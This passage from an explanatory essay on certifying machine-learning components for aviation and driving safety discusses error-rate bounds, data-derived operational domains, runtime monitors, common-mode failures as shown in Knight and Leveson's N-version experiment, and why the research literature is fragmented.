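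With no clear record of even one approved learned function, researchers cannot yet measure how reliably compliance produces functions that meet their failure limits. If 50 learned functions had followed the same process and long service had shown that all of them met their limits, then by the 3/n rule, up to 6% of functions developed this way might still miss theirs. An engineer could then start with about 94% confidence in the next function and update that figure with conservative Bayesian inference.

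The FAA's preference for evidence about the finished model avoids part of this problem. One specialist quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* would likewise verify each function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. But measurements of the finished model also depend on how it was developed. If a network makes errors on 2% of 10,000 test images, the upper bound of 3.2% on its error rate holds only if the engineers did not use those images to choose the network and the images represent real flights. An assessor cannot check either condition by examining the finished model, so she needs records of how the team collected the data and kept the test set separate.

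Process evidence is more convincing when it supports a measured error rate than when it replaces one. A measured rate backed by good records may be enough for a level D advisory system. It would not be enough for a level A function, because either the measured rate would still be many times too high or the test would be far too short to show that the rate is low enough.

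## Where the views part

An error rate is useful only if engineers agree on what counts as an error. They agree for some learned components, but for others nobody has found a definition that a computer could check. Much of the disagreement between the five views comes from this lack of a definition. Their supporters also disagree about whether safeguards tend to fail at the same time as the components they protect, and about whether better-organised research could combine the evidence or mathematical limits prevent this.

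### Can engineers write down the required behaviour?

Supporters of formal verification and contracts have to answer yes, at least for the parts they want to prove, but supporters of operating records can answer no because they count collisions, and people rarely dispute whether a collision happened.

The collision-avoidance table is the strongest evidence for answering yes, because a program can check a network against every entry. Nothing similar exists for pedestrian detection. A picture may show a reflection in a shop window, a life-size figure on a poster, a baby in a pram or a man halfway out of a parked car. Two careful people could label these pictures differently without either breaking a written rule.

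*Science of Safe AI* gives examples of safety requirements that range from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". It notes that formal verification often can't handle requirements about meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form.

Verification researchers can reply that partial requirements are enough to catch many errors. For example, a person cannot vanish between two frames taken a tenth of a second apart, and a mirror image of a street should contain as many people as the original. Engineers can test a detector against both rules without knowing the correct output for any image. But a detector that never reports anybody would also pass, so such rules can't replace a statement of what the detector has to find.

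#### Data as the requirement

Another proposal is to let the data serve as a specification. Delseny and colleagues support this, as do Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (2023). In *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain* (2021), Rabe, Milz and Mäder instead compare training data to the source code of ordinary software, which has to satisfy a specification.

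Engineers find mistakes in ordinary software by checking the code against a separate specification. If one set of images serves as both code and specification, the check can't reveal anything the images omit. A separate test set helps only if it doesn't repeat the omission. For example, if the labelling instructions leave out wheelchair users, the network will learn to ignore them, and a test set labelled the same way will count that as correct.

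According to the FAA, any replacement for the usual software standard would have to show that a system has three "Overarching Properties". *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) summarises them: the defined behaviour must capture what people want correctly and completely, the implementation must match that behaviour, and anything extra in the implementation must have no unacceptable effect on safety. A dataset could serve as the defined behaviour, but engineers would still have to compare it with what people want, which is the hard part for pedestrian detection. Tambon and colleagues found that the properties came without clear criteria for compliance, and that few developers seemed to have adopted them by 2021.

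#### Operating conditions from data

Engineers might have more success using data for the narrower purpose of defining a system's operational domain, the conditions in which it should work. Experts usually write this definition by hand. They can state the range of each quantity fairly easily, but they struggle to describe how the quantities depend on each other, such as how the safe landing speed changes with weather and visibility.

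Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded situations. Each situation is a point with numbers for quantities such as altitude and speed. The method places a bell-shaped bump over every point, with a height of 1 at the point itself. It then combines the heights of all N bumps at a new situation x into one score:

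α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points each contribute 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. The bumps are wide enough to bridge the gaps between points that are close together, and narrow around isolated points. The new situation belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold with the same kind of ranking rule as in conformal prediction, so that it excludes at most a chosen share of future situations like the recorded ones. If they also have examples from outside the domain, the program shrinks the bumps that contribute most at those points until the scores there are low enough.

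Christensen and colleagues tested this on simplified versions of the two ACAS X systems, whose true domains they knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then classified a million new points for each. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the true domain, compared with 79% of all the new points for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. However, with a threshold meant to exclude 10%, the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one.

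The 10% limit didn't fail here, because it applies when situations occur as often as they do in the recordings, and many of the test points came from parts of the domain that the recordings barely cover. This kind of mistake is relatively safe for a manufacturer, but the system would have to refuse many situations it was designed for.

The method also handled gaps in the domain much better than a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. When the researchers deliberately excluded one region of the vertical system's domain, the hull around the remaining points wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, and only 0.55% after they gave it examples of what to exclude.

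But Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting domain shows where data are plentiful, not where the system is safe. If a car company records thousands of drives at dusk, dusk will be inside the domain even if the detector misses people then. The method also needs a list of quantities that describe each situation. Nobody has a complete list for a city street, and adding quantities makes the task harder. In an artificial test with five quantities and few points, the region that the method's default setting produced at a fixed threshold shared with the true domain at most 3% of the volume they covered together. Christensen and colleagues present the domain as one piece of evidence for a safety case, alongside expert knowledge.

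#### A count that could settle it

Manufacturers could test whether written requirements are good enough by counting how many failures in service broke a requirement that engineers had written beforehand. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a small count of this kind. In 100 difficult scenarios, a neural network failed to meet its safety requirement 31 times without any sign of trouble. A monitor that checked the network against a specification detected 29 of these failures. The paper attributes at least one of the two misses to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor.

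If a count of several hundred failures on real roads gave a similar result, sceptics would have to accept that written requirements can catch most dangerous behaviour, even without a definition of "pedestrian". But if a third of the failures broke no written requirement, proofs and contracts would fail to cover much of the danger, and the case for relying on operating records would be much stronger.

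### Do the learned component and its safeguards fail together?

Suppose a learned component fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses 1 failure in 100. If the monitor is equally likely to miss any failure, the system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour. Now suppose that 10% of the component's failures have a cause that always defeats the monitor too, such as glare on a camera that both use. The monitor misses all of these and 1 in 100 of the rest, so the rate is

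10⁻⁴ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour

This is about 11 times the rate calculated for independent failures. The table shows undetected failures per million hours under different assumptions.

| Share of failures that always defeat the monitor | Monitor misses 1 in 100 of the others | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |

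When the monitor shares 10% of the controller's failures, making it ten times better at catching the others hardly changes the overall failure rate. Engineers would gain far more by reducing the shared failures, for example by giving the monitor a different kind of sensor.

Supporters of runtime assurance can argue that a short conventional program and a large neural network are so different that they will seldom fail for the same reason. Critics answer that some situations are difficult for any technology. Software engineers had much the same argument in the 1980s about N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. Some systems used two programs and compared their results. The Airbus A310's flap control disconnected if its two programs disagreed by more than a set amount, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals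 red if its programs disagreed.

#### The 27 programs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson, the engineer who later criticised safety cases, tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

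Knight and Leveson ran all 27 of the students' programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests.

If the programs' failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many. Under the same assumption, the published failure rates imply that three or more would have failed together in less than one of the million tests, but this happened in 704.

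Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. Program 25 failed only 97 tests. Program 3, from the other university, failed 94 of those 97, although it was right in 99.8% of tests overall. An engineer who chose program 3 to check program 25 because of that record would have had a very poor safeguard. Program 9 failed none of the 97 and would have been a much better choice.

These figures may overstate the danger somewhat. Each test produced 241 results, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of them was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail the same test in different ways, and a system that compared their outputs might detect the disagreement.

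About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The specification was clear on this point, so the students probably made the same mistake because people find the same parts of a problem hard.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs, since they had tested one small problem and most of the student programmers had less than a year of work experience. They concluded that systems with backup programs may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that backup programs are useless. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the pair answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some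 critics had misdescribed it. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would probably do little to prevent shared failures.

#### Networks and their monitors

The lesson probably also applies to two networks trained on the same images, since both would lack the same examples. Disagreement between networks is also harder to interpret. Two correct launch programs give the same answer, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out that two networks can both work properly and still give different results, for instance because they were trained on different data. Two pedestrian detectors will rarely draw exactly the same box, so engineers have to decide how much disagreement counts as a failure.

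*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) offers more direct evidence about monitors. It examines a network for landing aircraft by camera, which made errors on about 20% of the images in one test set. On images that the researchers had corrupted, a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs prevented many errors, but it also rejected images that the network could handle. A second monitor, which relied on mechanisms tied to the network, raised fewer alarms and caught fewer of the errors, because whatever disturbed the network tended to disturb the monitor as well.

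The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* did better, catching 94% of the failures in the difficult scenarios and raising no false alarms in normal operation. But with only 31 failures, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. For a component that fails at 10⁻⁴ an hour, that is about 1 to 21 undetected failures per million hours. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether the monitor belongs in the top or the bottom row of the table above.

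Monitors are most promising where engineers can write down the rules to be enforced. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe a railway interlocking, a system that keeps trains from getting conflicting routes. It combined an AI optimisation program with a monitor and met the highest safety integrity level. The program was not a neural network, but the arrangement would suit one. The monitor only had to check each proposed route against known rules, so it didn't have to do the program's difficult task. A monitor that has to find pedestrians is doing the same task as the detector, so it is more likely to miss the same people.

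#### How many failures would be enough

Engineers could settle the question for a particular system by collecting real failures of the learned component and counting how many the monitor missed. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1%, they would need about 300 failures without a single miss. At 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, that takes 3 million hours, or 300 days for a thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day. The engineers would also need a way to find the failures the monitor missed, such as a slower and more accurate analysis of the recordings.

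This approach doesn't work for the strictest aviation limit, 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. To reduce the failure rate to that level from 10⁻⁴, the monitor must miss no more than 1 failure in 100,000. Showing this would require observing 300,000 failures, which would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing the complete system. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to backup programs.

Difficult scenarios produce failures much faster, but engineers would then have to show that the monitor misses the same share of failures in ordinary use. Knight and Leveson suggested learning from hardware designers, who look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their backups different. This can reduce shared failures considerably, but it can't show how many remain.

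### Is the mathematics or the organisation to blame?

Some researchers think the evidence remains fragmented because specialists work separately. If they are right, shared projects and shared data could fix much of the problem. But if the difficulty is mathematical, specialists would get stuck even when working together.

Literature reviews show that research on certifying machine learning has been uneven. Tambon and colleagues selected 217 papers from more than 13,000 search results, covering work published between 2015 and September 2020, mainly for transport. They sorted the papers into robustness, uncertainty, explanation, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification. Only 14 papers, about 6%, proposed a way to certify a system directly. They also found that researchers mostly studied the topics separately.

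Rabe and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on automated driving and sorted them by stage of development. The counts for the stages add up to 60 because some papers cover more than one stage.

| Stage | Papers | Evaluated with numbers | Evaluated without numbers | Not evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the operational domain | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Collecting and preparing data | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training and checking the model | 32 | 23 | 5 | 4 |
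| Integrating the model into the system | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

More than half of the papers concern the model, and 72% of those have a numerical evaluation, compared with 25% of the papers on other stages. The sample is small because the team took only the first 40 results from each of four databases. But Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, who called the literature "vast and fragmented", saw a similar pattern in 2023. They found active research on checking models and little on managing data or controlling mistakes in training.

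#### What researchers get credit for

Benchmarks are one likely reason for the imbalance. The most common datasets in the papers that Tambon and colleagues reviewed were standard image collections, including MNIST, with handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR, with colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Experiments on such small images are quick and need little computing power, and researchers can easily compare their results. No comparable benchmark measures how well a team has joined several kinds of evidence into one argument.

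Benchmarks can drive progress, and competition on shared problems has probably helped make the ACAS Xu networks easy to check. But benchmarks can also keep attention on questions that matter less on the road. According to *Science of Safe AI*, research on attacks in computer vision often covers only small changes in pixel values and leaves out rain and fog. It proposes shared benchmarks that cover various safety problems, so that different communities can exchange ideas more easily.

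Researchers also publish in different places. The most common venues in Tambon and colleagues' review were large machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. Rabe and colleagues most often found papers at conferences on intelligent transport, software engineering, robotics and dependable computing. The results differ partly because the two teams used different search terms, but a reader who followed only one group of conferences would miss much of the work.

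Isolation from industry is a weaker explanation, because about 40% of the papers in Tambon and colleagues' review came from companies or collaborations with them. However, companies can contribute to a paper without publishing the evidence behind a product. Sivakumar and colleagues report that even researchers who propose new methods for machine-learning safety cases often don't publish a complete one. Apart from rare exceptions like SMIRK, others then have little material for studying how the parts of a safety case fit together. Money may matter too. The workshop participants thought industry gives safety a lower priority because its value is hard to turn into revenue.

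#### Specialisation and its limits

Aircraft makers employ separate experts on engines, structures and aerodynamics because nobody can master all three. This specialisation works because the experts exchange results in a form the others can use, such as the largest load a wing has to carry.

Some of the division in safety research arises because people need different techniques for different jobs. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) places techniques on the V-model of development. Safer training methods help developers, tests help purchasers decide whether to buy the system, and monitors help operators. Techniques that examine a model's internal workings are better for single components, while those that look only at inputs and outputs often suit complete systems. A purchaser can therefore have good reasons to use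 different methods from a developer. But Ellis and colleagues also found no framework for comparing how thorough and effective the techniques are, so a purchaser would struggle to tell whether its own tests cover what the developer's evidence leaves out.

The uneven paper counts also fit a mathematical explanation. A researcher can score a detector against labelled images, but has no correct answer for scoring a description of every condition on a city street. Fewer people may work on such problems because they are harder, and one would expect few numerical evaluations. Conferences and funding also can't make it possible to calculate a rate per hour from a rate per image alone.

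Both explanations are probably partly right. Organisation explains why so few people tried to combine evidence, and recent work shows that more effort can help. ScenicProver combined proofs with simulations in 2025. For one stage, Rabe and colleagues had found only one paper that offered a method with detailed numerical tests, and Christensen and colleagues have since added another. But ScenicProver still had to assume that the sensor makers' guarantees held, so technical obstacles remain even when one team does all the work.

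A company could test these views by giving one team of specialists in formal methods, machine learning, control and safety engineering full access to a vehicle and all the evidence about it. The team would publish a predicted range for the vehicle's crash rate before it went into service. If several such teams gave narrow, accurate ranges, the old division of labour would be mostly to blame. If their ranges were wrong or too wide to be useful, more cooperation would not be enough. For ordinary crashes, the answer would come quickly. At Waymo's past rate of about 1.3 possibly reportable crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would have about 130 in a year, enough to check a prediction to within roughly 20%.
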